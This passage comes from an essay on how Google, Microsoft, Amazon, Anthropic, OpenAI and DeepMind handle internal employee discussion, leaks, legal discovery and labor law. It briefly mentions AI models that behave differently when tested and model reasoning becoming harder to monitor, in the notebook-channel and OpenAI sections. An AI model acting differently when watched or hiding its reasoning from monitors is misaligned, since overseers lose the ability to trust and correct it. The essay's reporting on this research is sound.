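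In November 2025 Microsoft gave employees a new way to report such concerns by adding a section called Trusted Technology Review to its Integrity Portal, the internal site where they already reported misconduct and security problems, according to Halverson in *Pressured on Israel work, Microsoft asks employees to flag violations*. Employees can use the portal anonymously, and their reports go to a central team. Someone who knew about the storage in the Netherlands could now report it without facing an angry thread, but colleagues who knew another part of the story would never see the report. Smith also promised stricter checks before the company signs contracts, GeekWire reported. In June 2026 Microsoft announced more reporting channels and tighter human rights checks on its work with security agencies, according to Adelson (2026), writing in Hebrew for the news site ynet.

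### Amazon's Slack posts

Amazon had already restricted its larger mailing lists in 2020. After employees used the lists to criticize the treatment of warehouse workers during the pandemic, it told moderators of any list with more than 500 people to approve every post in advance, and it required the moderators to be managers of a certain rank. Amazon said it had begun enforcing an old policy after an audit, but employees said it had rarely enforced the policy before, according to ITPro's *Amazon limits internal communication amid surging employee activism*.

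Slack was less tightly controlled, and some of what employees wrote there was vile. The Jerusalem Post reported that messages leaked during the war in Gaza from a channel with more than 3,000 members included pro-Hamas posts and insults aimed at released hostages. In 2025 Jewish Insider reported that employees had shared conspiracy theories about Jews in a Slack channel and compared Palestinian terrorists with Sasha Troufanov, an Amazon employee whom militants had held hostage in Gaza. Jewish colleagues could hardly be expected to put up with this at work, and companies need to moderate such channels.

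The best-known disciplinary case involved Ahmed Shahrour, a Palestinian software engineer in Amazon's Whole Foods business. On September 8, 2025, he criticized Project Nimbus in an email to the chief executive, Andy Jassy, and in several Slack channels. He urged colleagues to join a new group to end the contract and called the effort an "intifada", the word for past Palestinian uprisings against Israeli occupation. Amazon suspended him with pay that day. It also removed his posts and cut off his email. A human resources representative told him that a post "may violate multiple policies", according to Newsio's *Amazon suspends engineer who protested company's work with Israeli government* (2025). Shahrour said the company did not tell him which ones.

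Amazon fired Shahrour on October 13, saying he had misused company resources by posting "numerous non-work-related messages" about the conflict. In the same dispute, it also cited statements meant to "threaten, intimidate, coerce or interfere with" leaders and colleagues, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fires Employee Who Protested Company's Ties to Israel* (2025). Shahrour called the firing retaliation intended to protect the contract from internal scrutiny.

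If Shahrour threatened anyone, Amazon was right to act, and some colleagues may well have found "intifada" threatening. But in its other ground, Amazon, like Microsoft, treated messages about its own contract as unrelated to work. Under that reading, employees can discuss how to build a product but not whether a particular customer should have it. Because Amazon deleted the posts, colleagues who missed them have to rely on one side's account of them.

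Amazon evidently still tolerated some employee criticism of its leaders and technology on other subjects. In June 2025, when Jassy wrote that AI would reduce the need for some jobs, staff criticized him openly in Slack channels. One wrote that there was "nothing more motivating on a Tuesday" than reading that AI would replace them, according to Quartz. A year later, Maiberg found that employees were also mocking the company's faulty AI coding tool on Slack.

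### How the three companies compare

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricted | Votes on original questions; political posts on Memegen | Emails with certain words; some posts about protests | An engineer's posts against Nimbus |
| Means | AI summaries; a posted notice | An automatic filter; deletion | Deletion, suspension and dismissal |
| Stated reason | Less repetition and more questions; fewer political arguments | Unwanted mass email and disruption | Misuse of company resources; threatening language |
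| Likely effect on technical doubts | Broad, since it covers questions on every subject | Narrow, but hard for the sender to notice | Small, unless the doubt concerns a disputed contract |

Ask is the mildest of these measures, since Google fired nobody for asking a question and employees could still read the original questions. It is also the measure most likely to affect an engineer with a technical doubt, because it changes how every question reaches the people who answer. Amazon treated Shahrour far more harshly, but an engineer there who thought a coding tool was broken had little reason to expect the same treatment.

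Some of the objections did move elsewhere, most clearly in Shahrour's case. After Amazon removed his posts, he published his argument on Medium, a public blogging site, and handed out flyers outside Amazon's Seattle offices. When he entered the lobby of one building, security staff warned him that he was trespassing and that they would report him to the police if he didn't leave. At Microsoft the causes are harder to identify, because employees had started a petition, interrupted events and spoken to reporters before the email filter existed. Lopez blamed the leaders' silence, so unanswered questions may have driven people out of the forums more than the filter did. Some employees presumably moved to private groups on Signal or similar apps, but nobody outside those groups can say how many.

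Flyers and petitions suit an ethical objection, since the public can understand it and the press had already reported the main facts about the contracts. They are of little use to an engineer who thinks a safety test is wrong. To explain the fault to the public, the engineer would have to reveal how the system works, and could lose their job for that alone.

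## Lawsuits, leaks and trade secrets as reasons to close internal talk

Google, Microsoft and Amazon mostly justified these restrictions as preventing disruption at work. Companies also have reasons to limit even polite internal discussion, because their lawyers worry that an opponent will quote a message in court and their security teams worry that a thief or rival will use it. An engineer's warning about a product raises both worries, because it usually combines an admission that something is wrong with details of how the product works.

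### Candid messages as evidence

Before a US civil trial, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, including chats and forum posts, in a process called discovery. If an engineer posts that a product is unsafe and it later injures someone, the injured person's lawyers can use the post to argue that the company knew of the danger, even if the engineer was only guessing.

Google trained its employees to "communicate with care". Court documents quoted in 404 Media's *Here’s 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* include instructions to address emails to a lawyer, mark them as privileged and ask the lawyer a question. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold genuine requests for legal advice, but copying in a lawyer does not make an ordinary business email privileged. According to filings summarized in Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations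 in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* (2025), the training also described "off the record" chats as better than email for sensitive topics because Google did not keep them. Google deleted these chats after 24 hours unless an employee had turned history on.

Google compared such messages to a phone call or a conversation in person, which nobody expects a company to record. But a company that expects a lawsuit has to keep relevant evidence, and Google left employees to decide which chats to save. Judges in three antitrust cases criticized it for this. In March 2023 Judge James Donato, who heard the case brought by Epic Games, found that Google "fell strikingly short" of its duty. He later told the jury that it could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

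Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolized online search, was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes to avoid a paper trail", Legal Dive reported. According to PYMNTS, he imposed no penalty for this because the evidence was sufficient without the chats and Google's intent did not affect the claims. But he warned that a company that relies on its employees to identify evidence does so at its own peril.

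Judge Leonie Brinkema heard the third case, about online advertising. In a 2008 memo, Google's lawyer Kent Walker had told staff that their chats would be off the record by default. Brinkema said the memo contained "incredible smoking guns", according to PYMNTS. In April 2025 she found a "systemic disregard of the evidentiary rules" but declined to punish Google "at this juncture" (IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025)). The judges in the last two cases both said that their leniency did not mean approval, but a cynical lawyer might still conclude from these cases that deleting chats is worth the risk.

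None of these cases was about product safety or showed that an employee kept quiet about a fault, but people are unlikely to apply such training only to competition law. Suppose an engineer suspects that a safety test misses dangerous answers. If she asks about it in a chat that disappears the next day, a colleague who could explain the problem may never see the question. If she emails a lawyer instead, the lawyer probably can't judge the test, and she can't forward the email widely without risking legal privilege. She could also wait until she is certain. Detert and Edmondson found that many employees already believe they need solid data before speaking up, and advice to avoid speculation in writing gives them another reason to wait.

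Some of this advice is sensible. "The test missed 12 of 40 dangerous answers and I don't know why" is more useful to colleagues and fairer to the company than "this thing will kill people". But the most damaging document in court is usually a warning that nobody answered. If a manager replies that the team has repeated the test, found the cause and delayed the release, the same thread becomes evidence that the company took care. So a company can reduce its legal risk by answering more warnings, as well as by writing fewer of them down.

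### Harassment law and labor law

The First Amendment restricts only the government, as the law professor Len Niehoff told Fortune in 2022. Private employers can therefore limit what staff say at work, and often do, though employees sometimes assume they have a right to free speech on a company forum. A union contract can give employees more freedom.

Anti-discrimination law gives employers a reason to use this power. An employer can be liable for harassment between coworkers if it is severe or frequent enough to create a hostile working environment and the employer knew or should have known about it but failed to act. A company would struggle to claim it didn't know about a post that thousands of people saw on its own network. One offensive post rarely supports a successful claim, but a cautious company will delete posts long before a court would require it to. A ban can also create legal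 risk. Niehoff could imagine an employee arguing that Meta's rule on abortion was itself sex discrimination.

The National Labor Relations Act limits what employers can ban by protecting employees' right to "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection", as quoted by JD Supra, a legal news site. This covers employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the Act, and its interpretation changes when a different party wins the presidency.

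Since August 2023 the NLRB has judged workplace rules by the standard it set in Stericycle. According to the law firm Benesch, the NLRB's general counsel, who acts as its prosecutor, must show that a rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their rights. The rule is then presumed unlawful unless the employer proves that it serves a legitimate and substantial business interest and that a narrower rule would not do. SHRM, an association of human resources staff, gives the example of a broad ban on negative comments about the company, which could discourage people from discussing their pay. Meta's rule against "criticizing, or antagonizing" colleagues or board members might face the same objection.

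The Stericycle test may not last. In August 2026 the general counsel, Crystal Carey, said she was asking the Board to overturn it in a case involving Honeywell, though regional offices would keep applying it in the meantime. By custom, overturning a precedent takes three votes, and Republicans gained a 3–1 majority that month, according to Teachout (2026), in *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions*. If the Board did overturn the test, it would probably return to a 2017 standard that was easier for employers to meet.

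The Board's new majority has already reduced protection for angry posts. Harassment law and labor law can conflict when an employee uses abusive language to complain about working conditions. In 2020 the Board acknowledged that its older tests had not accounted for employers' duties under other laws, and had sometimes stopped employers from disciplining people for racial slurs or obscene posts about managers (Hinshaw's *NLRB Clarifies its Section 7 Evidentiary Standard for Evaluating Employer Discipline*). It restored the older tests in 2023, then dropped them again in September 2026, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

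Employers also own the forums. In a 2019 case about a casino, the Board ruled that employees have no legal right to use an employer's email and other technology for non-work talk, as long as the employer's restrictions don't discriminate (NLRB's *Board Restores Employers’ Right to Restrict Use of Email*). On October 28, 2026, it applied a 2019 ruling, apparently the same one, to uphold Tesla's limits on the use of company technology at a New York factory where employees were organizing, according to Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*. A company could therefore probably close its Slack to all non-work talk, but its legal position would be weaker if it allowed chat about football and banned chat about unions.

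A recent case at a small software company shows how uncertain the protection can be. An employee of Vermont Information Processing made a spreadsheet where colleagues could share their salaries. Within 90 minutes of finding it, managers disabled his account, fired him and took the spreadsheet down. The company later fired three others who had discussed the matter in chats. In May 2026 an appeals court held that the first dismissal was unlawful but rejected the Board's findings on the other three, as NLRB (2026) reported. The original complaint was about creating and sharing the spreadsheet. The court accepted that chats about the spreadsheet and the first dismissal were part of the same activity, but the Board had also relied on chats about "workplace conditions", a phrase the court said could mean anything from salaries to cafeteria options. The court did not decide that employers may fire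 people for such chats, but the three employees lost their case partly because their chats had moved on to other subjects.

Employees' own safety counts as a working condition. In April 2026 the Board upheld a finding that a company had unlawfully banned discussion of Covid-19 concerns and pay and fired someone for breaking the ban (Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026)). But an engineer who says a chatbot gives deadly diving advice is trying to protect customers, and one who opposes a military contract is usually trying to protect strangers. Neither is obviously seeking "mutual aid or protection" for employees. Either engineer may also be acting alone, and the Act does not cover supervisors.

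| Invented post | Likely protection under the Act |
|---|---|
| "Night shifts are making our team ill. Who will join me in asking for a change?" | Strong, because employees are acting together over their own conditions |
| "We have too much AI-written code to review and are missing mistakes. We need more reviewers." | Reasonable, because workload is a working condition |
| "This safety test misses half the dangerous answers." | Weak, because only customers are at risk |
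| "We shouldn't sell this to the military." | Weak, unless employees connect it to their own work |

Carey wants to narrow the protection further. Maynard Nexsen's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Roadmap for Reversing Biden-Era Labor Decisions* reports that she has criticized earlier decisions for protecting conduct only "tenuously connected" with employees' legal rights. Whistleblower laws cover some warnings about products, but they mostly protect reports to regulators or managers and seldom protect a post to thousands of colleagues.

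This helps explain why company rules often exempt talk about pay and conditions but not talk about product faults. Google's 2019 settlement with the NLRB, for example, concerned only talk about pay and conditions. Lawyers write the exemptions that the law requires, and no general US law requires one for an engineer's doubts about a test, so a company that wants to hear those doubts has to add the exemption itself.

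### Leaks and access to AI models

Google and Facebook both cut access for large numbers of employees after a few people leaked. Facebook closed its research groups after Haugen's disclosures. A company rarely knows who will leak next, but it can quickly remove everyone's access. The security team also has an incentive to do so, because executives will blame it for the next leak, but nobody will blame it for a fault that a curious colleague with access would have found.

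AI companies have more to lose than most if their secrets get out. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Training methods are also valuable, and in one respect they are harder to protect than the weights, because the weights are a very large file and someone may be able to explain a useful training trick to a rival in a sentence.

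In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security. Employees could open only the projects they were cleared for, a practice called "information tenting". The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported that while OpenAI was developing o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, only people with access to the project could discuss it. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and introduced biometric checks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reported that the company also vetted staff more closely.

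The changes sped up after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a competing model in January 2025. *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI said DeepSeek had copied its models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Tenting protects algorithms and unreleased products from spies and talkative employees, but it would do little to prevent distillation, because anyone who can use the public product can collect its answers. OpenAI had also restricted discussion of o1 before DeepSeek's release, so the rival model can't be the only reason for the practice.

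Anthropic separates some information too, although it describes its culture as open. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that the company shared each method for making training more efficient only with the people who needed it. Many employees could then leak one secret, but very few could leak them all. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protection for the weights of its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on how much data can leave its network. Such limits make weights harder to steal but still let colleagues read test results.

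Anthropic's safety policy lists "internal employees" and corporate espionage teams among the attackers the company should be able to stop. The article *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company probably can't, and notes that the corporate teams would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. If the article is right, Anthropic may need stricter controls on its own staff.

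However, restricting what employees could read would not have prevented two leaks at Anthropic. In late March 2026 a misconfigured content system left nearly 3,000 of the company's internal files open to the public. Five days later a routine update accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool (Shazhaev (2026), in *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week*).

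### What a closed project costs

A safety researcher outside a closed project may read in a summary that the model refused 98% of dangerous requests. She can't check whether the test questions were in the training data, which would make the score meaningless. She also can't see whether the team tested the version it plans to release, or whether it ran five tests and reported only the best one. The team may have made none of these mistakes, but she has to take its word for it.

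In an invented example, a project has a fault that its 50 team members are unlikely to notice because they share the same assumptions. Each ordinary reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spotting the fault and a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the project's main secret. The company could also clear 20 expert reviewers, who each have a 5% chance of spotting the fault and are no more likely to leak the secret.

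| Who can read the project | Chance that someone spots the fault | Chance that someone leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 team members | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 team members and 20 reviewers | 66% | 0.7% |
| 5,000 employees | 99% | 39% |

Opening the project to everyone is better than leaving it to its team if the fault would do more than about 40% as much harm as the leak. If there is only a one in ten chance that the project has such a fault, the fault would have to do about four times as much harm as the leak. A model that might help someone make a weapon could easily do that much harm, but a minor error in a coding tool probably would not. A stolen model could also cause serious harm, so safety is a reason for secrecy as well as for openness.

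The reviewers look worthwhile in this example only because the company picked people who were especially good at spotting the fault. If they were no better at it than anyone else, the 66% would fall to 7%. Much of the value of an open forum comes from readers nobody would have thought to invite, like the engineers from outside Google's advertising team who fixed its advertisements.

A team could reach more of these readers by sharing a redacted document with the whole company that includes its test questions, results and failed attempts but leaves out the training method. Readers could then catch a fault that is visible in the results, but they could miss one in the part the team removed, such as training the model on the test questions. The people who redact the document may not realize what an outsider would need.

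Companies can also let employees use a model without letting them copy it. Google's employees found Bard's dangerous answers without needing its weights or training methods. Companies could give all staff a short list of closed projects, with a contact for each, so that they know what they can ask to see, though some projects are too sensitive to list.

Reviewers cleared to see a secret project need a way to reach people outside it. Yonatan Zunger's privacy team lacked one on Dragonfly, Google's secret search engine for China. A company could let its reviewers post their conclusion to all staff without the secret details. A post such as "Three of the five reviewers think this test is unsound" would give a thief almost nothing useful, and any employee could ask about it at the next all-hands meeting.

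## The open Slack, memo and document cultures that AI labs describe

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks. Employees call the meeting a Dario Vision Quest, or DVQ, a name he tried to resist because it made him sound like someone "smoking peyote". He works from a three- or four-page document, covers three or four topics, such as new models, competitors and geopolitics, and then takes questions. A large fraction of the staff attend in person or online.

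The meeting resembles Google's TGIF before 2019. Amodei did not explain how he chooses the questions, and that choice matters as much here as it did with Google's Ask tool. The written document may improve on Google's format, because if employees can read it afterwards, they can quote the exact sentence they think is wrong.

Amodei also has his own Slack channel, where he comments on what he sees at the company, addresses worries that show up in internal surveys, and answers employees' questions. His posts are often long and draw equally long replies, according to the website Founded, and the exchanges form an archive of the company's arguments. Amodei said he wanted a reputation for telling employees the truth and avoiding "corpo speak", and that speaking to them directly works better than passing a message through six levels of managers.

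### Notebook channels

Other employees have channels like Amodei's. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, said in *Head of Growth (Anthropic)*, an April 2026 podcast episode from Lenny's Newsletter, that everyone has a "notebook" channel, which works like a personal Twitter feed inside Slack. People post what they are thinking about, what is working and sometimes something provocative. Colleagues can join each other's notebooks, so members of Avasare's team, which tries to win more customers, can follow what researchers are writing.

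A notebook is a better place than an all-hands to raise an early technical doubt, because its readers expect unfinished thoughts. A researcher who writes in her own notebook that two test runs disagree and she doesn't know why is only reporting on her week, so she may not feel she needs solid data first. Her readers also learn what she knows about. But nobody has to reply, and the people responsible for the test may not follow her notebook.

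Avasare also said that Anthropic encourages employees to "argue with Dario". After one all-hands, someone who disagreed with Amodei wrote in Amodei's notebook channel that they hadn't appreciated how he had said something, and a big debate followed. Detert and Edmondson's interviewees would have thought it very unwise to criticize a chief executive where colleagues could read it.

However, the complaint was about how Amodei had phrased something, and Avasare did not say how Amodei answered or whether anything changed. A company can easily tolerate complaints about tone. An example of a researcher arguing that a safety test was unsound would be much better evidence, because Anthropic might then have to delay a model while its competitors released theirs.

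Leaders also use notebooks to spread their own views. Avasare had recently posted about being comfortable "leaving money on the table", so that new engineers would learn not to squeeze every dollar out of customers. He told Lenny's Newsletter that such posts prevent "drift" as a company grows and help leaders run "a tighter ship". A manager could also use them to teach new engineers to report faults early. But new employees who have just read their leaders' views may hesitate to post opposing ones.

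Some of this writing goes to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as background for the tasks employees give it. Avasare also uses Cowork, one of the company's AI tools, to search Slack for teams whose plans have diverged. Software like this could be very useful for technical doubts, because it can read far more notebooks than a person can and might reveal that two teams have each described half of the same fault. But employees would have to trust that nobody uses the same search to find out who disagrees with management. Researchers who study whether Claude behaves differently during tests also have an obvious reason to keep their notes away from it.

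### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding tool Codex, published an essay about the company in July 2025, a few weeks after he left. He received only about ten emails in a year there because everything ran on Slack, according to NDTV's *Pretty Workable* (2025). As a former employee, he had less reason than an executive to promote the company.

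But a company can run on Slack without being open, because Slack also has private channels and direct messages. Gizmodo drew on French-Owen's essay to describe OpenAI as far more secretive than Apple, and by then OpenAI was restricting some projects to people cleared for them. French-Owen also wrote that teams varied so much that there was "no single OpenAI experience", as quoted in Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution*. He spent his year there on a coding product, so his account can't show how freely the safety researchers argued.

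After OpenAI fired three of those researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October 2026, they told the company's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until the previous week staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They had a motive for saying so, because part of their defence was that they had followed the norms of the time, but their readers knew the company well and could have contradicted them. They also mentioned that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so hundreds of people were willing to take a position on how the industry should develop AI.

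The three gave no example of the company acting on a technical doubt that someone had posted openly. Much of their work was finding such problems. Tomek Korbak, for instance, had investigated why the written reasoning of OpenAI's newer models had become harder to monitor. A person whose job is to find faults needs less courage to report one than a colleague who notices it by accident.

Korbak and colleagues describe OpenAI's openness as resting more on custom than on written rules. They asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, so that nobody would have to guess. An informal custom works while everyone agrees about it, but in a dispute, an employee who relied on it has no written rule to cite.

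Much less public detail exists about everyday discussion at Google DeepMind. The AI lab belongs to Google, so its history includes that of Google's forums. Its staff also had a dispute over open discussion in 2026.

### Who gives these accounts

Most of the praise for Anthropic's openness comes from Amodei and Avasare, two managers who gave long, friendly interviews in the year the company went public. Later articles largely repeat them. Digital Today summarized a Business Insider report on Avasare's podcast interview, so at least three outlets carried his recollection of a single argument. Digital Today also made a sensible point that Avasare had not, that how a company reviews the problems people raise matters more than openness itself.

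Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, also said he had not met any colleague who had "checked out". His enthusiasm is a little more convincing because he came to the company as a sceptic who knew nobody there, but employees who have lost faith in it may not tell someone in his position.

People who have left Anthropic describe more pressure to agree. The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the company, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes its article at length. The Post found that Amodei's memos and talks had established beliefs that staff treated as obvious, such as that AI will inevitably supersede humans. Anthropic gave even back-office applicants a "culture interview", and a hiring manager told one unsuccessful candidate that it was a bit like asking "are you ready for the cult".

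A shared mission probably discourages some doubts and encourages others. Someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity has a strong motive to report a bad safety test. That person would find it harder to tell thousands of committed colleagues that Anthropic should not build the model at all. Amodei said everyone at the company debates how best to accomplish the mission, which is a narrower question than whether the mission is right. Some of the Post's sources, including one who had left that year, asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation from Anthropic. Former employees of many companies do the same, but it fits badly with a culture in which people say they can challenge anyone.

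Leaders who speak very frankly may not have the effect they intend. Quiroz-Gutierrez compared Amodei's style to the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, who founded the investment firm Bridgewater and urged employees to criticize even senior colleagues. Some critics of Dalio's method think it could make employees more closed off. This seems most likely for people who dislike arguing in public, who may be as good as anyone at spotting faults.

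Outside judgements of Anthropic's safety culture are mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, called it relatively strong but still inadequate. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) cited three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep that culture as it grew. These opinions are about the whole company and don't show whether its Slack channels catch errors. Anthropic's internal surveys might show that, and publishing the share of staff in each team who say they would post about a flawed test would tell outsiders more than another podcast could.

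### The memos that got out

Amodei can write frankly only if employees keep his posts private, and for years nearly all of them did. *Dario's big leak* (Heath, 2026) found two cases in which one of his long notes to staff had reached the press.

Amodei wrote the earlier note in the summer of 2025 to tell employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf states. He had argued publicly that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI, and he expected people to call him a hypocrite. He also worried that investors who might put in more money later would gain "soft power" over the company. Employees therefore heard the case against the decision from the person making it, which is rare in any company. Outsiders who saw the memo could use the same arguments to criticize him.

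The March 2026 leak did more damage. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On Friday, February 27, President Trump said the government would stop using Anthropic's products, the defence secretary said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Within a few hours, Amodei wrote his staff a memo. He called OpenAI "mendacious", according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima carried, and its employees "sort of a gullible bunch". He also likened Trump to a dictator. The Information published the memo the following Wednesday.

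Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, reported that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute, and that the memo encouraged officials to carry out their threat. Reporters at The Information also thought the memo had derailed the talks (Wingfield, Woo and colleagues, *In Anthropic Feuds, the Personal Collides With the Political*). They may be right, but the memo's effect on the designation is hard to establish, because the government had announced the designation before Amodei wrote the memo, and its formal letter reached Anthropic on the day the memo leaked.

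Amodei apologized the next day for the tone of the post. He wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that he had written it on a difficult day and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Amodei, 2026). A month earlier he had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that you can be "entirely unfiltered" with people you trust. Employees who read the memo that Friday could not have known that he would disown parts of it on Thursday. The same could happen with a technical judgement. If a chief executive hastily writes that a worrying test result looks fine, thousands of people may treat the question as settled.

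Albergotti thought the memo was unnecessary because everyone at Anthropic already knew Amodei's opinion from his public protest. But Heath noted that it also contained a detailed account of why Amodei thought he could not reach a deal, which employees would have had trouble getting elsewhere. Amodei could have given them that account without the insults.

Anthropic does not seem to have closed any forum because of the leak. Avasare was still recommending arguments with Dario Amodei that April, and in November the Post reported that the long Slack memos and twice-monthly talks continued. Google, by contrast, had cut back TGIF partly because of leaks. Amodei may well write more cautiously now, but outsiders could not tell unless more of his internal writing leaked.

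In June 2026, ordinary employees' conversations leaked too. The White House had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and The New York Times saw chats in which staff tried to work out why. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one asked. Others shared contradictory news reports or wondered whether the order would harm the planned share sale. The chats let employees see that their colleagues were equally confused, but six days later they still had few answers, and the company's leaders may not have had the missing information either.

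In 2022 Amodei wrote in a memo to colleagues that he saw a 20 to 30 percent chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it. The Post found the memo in court records four years later. Anthropic had also warned of catastrophic risks in public. The memo contains the gravest safety concern in any of these documents, and Amodei was the person best placed to act on it.

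### What growth does to the channels

Amodei gave Anthropic's size as 2,500 people in February 2026. The Times put it at roughly 3,000 in June, and Nolan reported more than 5,000 by late November. At least half of the staff in November had therefore worked there for less than ten months. OpenAI had grown just as quickly, from 1,000 to 3,000 people in the little more than a year that French-Owen worked there. By the end of that time, he had been at the company longer than about 70% of his colleagues (Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*). He wrote that "everything breaks" when a company grows that fast, starting with how it communicates.

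One problem as a company grows is that employees no longer have time to read everyone's notebook posts. If every employee wrote one post a week and each took two minutes to read, reading them all would take a little over eight hours a week at a company of 250. At a company of 5,000, it would take about 167 of the 168 hours in a week.

Suppose instead that each employee reads 50 randomly chosen posts a week, and that only five people in the company would recognize a particular fault from a colleague's description. An average post then has 50 readers whatever the size of the company, so they make up a smaller share of the staff as the company grows.

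| Employees | Share who read an average post | Chance that at least one of the five experts reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 67% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 5% |

Real readers don't choose at random. Specialists follow each other, so a doubt about a safety test will usually reach other people who work on safety tests, and the true chances should be much better than these. Growth removes the unexpected readers, though good search tools, or an AI model that reads everything, could bring some of them back.

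Leaders' channels have the opposite problem of too many readers. If every employee posted in Amodei's channel once a year, he would have about one post to answer each working day in a company of 250, and 20 a day in a company of 5,000. He would have to ignore some, and could easily put off an obscure technical question. An engineer may also feel that a doubt about one calculation doesn't belong in front of the entire company, and put it in her own notebook instead, where far fewer people would see it.

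Employees' access to internal discussion can shrink, as can their attention to it. Ivan Vendrov, who held a junior role at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, now calls it a massive organization with "many silos and secrets" (Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*). He says he has very little idea what happens there today, so this is only an impression. But a researcher certainly can't write about the company's need-to-know training methods in a notebook that anyone may join.

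The internal arguments and posts from these labs that have become public are about tone, money, rivals and governments. Researchers presumably also discuss failed tests on Slack every day, but those threads stay inside the company, so outsiders can't judge from the public record how well the channels handle technical doubts.

Amodei has described how a decision might bypass this discussion. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast he was worried that someone would come into his office with half a page of text and give him two minutes to choose between two options, and that he would pick one because he had to eat lunch. That choice might turn out to be the most consequential of all. A good objection that an engineer had posted the week before could affect it only if someone in the room had read the post.

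## Disputes over open discussion at Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2026

In the first months of 2026, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to persuade Google to refuse any Pentagon contract that would let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He posted in an open channel, organized a petition, circulated memos and messaged executives directly, but Google signed a Pentagon contract anyway. By the autumn, his former colleagues in London were in dispute with DeepMind over closed chat channels and a lifetime ban on criticizing the company. By then, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, who said their colleagues were now afraid to speak.

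### Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* is the fullest account of the campaign. He avoided quoting private conversations and warned that readers couldn't verify his descriptions of them, so the executives' side is mostly missing.

Turner's first complaint was about Google's cloud customers. In January, officers of the US Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department. He wrote to Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, who suggested emailing the chief executives of Google (Pichai), DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Google Cloud (Thomas Kurian). Turner emailed all three, and none of them replied.

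Meanwhile, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. On February 26, the day before its deadline for Anthropic, Turner posted in DeepMind's current-events channel. He pointed out that "lawful" would cover uses such as autonomous weapons and the AI analysis of bulk data on citizens, which surveillance laws had not anticipated. He urged the industry to "stand strong with Anthropic" and asked colleagues how they could ensure that Google upheld its AI principles. The post received more than 125 heart reactions.

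Turner understood that Google disliked employees organizing through large channels, so he wrote privately to the people who had clicked the heart instead of asking for signatures in a channel. Within a day or two, he and a few friends had about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research staff on a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop such a deal.

The reactions gave Turner his only quick way to find out which colleagues agreed with him, which a private message could not have done. But managers could see the same names. If DeepMind had hidden the reactions, as Meta hid votes at an all-hands in 2025, those employees would have had some protection, but Turner would have found it much harder to identify them.

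Turner told signers not to share the petition outside the company, and he says he never spoke to reporters during the campaign, but The New York Times reported on the petition.

In March Turner helped recruit signatures for a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Eighteen DeepMind employees signed, eight of them through him, and so did Dean. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, the signatures added to some officials' worries that Google might back out of a deal, as it had with Project Maven in 2018. This is decent evidence that employees affected the negotiations, but not that they improved the terms, since a company with a reputation for backing out might offer more to win the customer's trust.

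### Assurances and a proposal

Throughout March, senior managers told Turner not to worry, saying that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He didn't believe them. He wrote a memo, full of citations, arguing that Google would probably give in. His reasons were that Google had complied with the government when less was at stake, held many government contracts, and faced antitrust cases, and that DeepMind's AI principles had become vague. As far as he could tell, the memo persuaded none of the senior people he showed it to.

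The managers may have believed what they told Turner. But if one of them had written it in the discussion channel, any reader could have quoted it back to them in April and asked what had changed. Because they said it in private, only Turner and a few others knew there was a change to explain.

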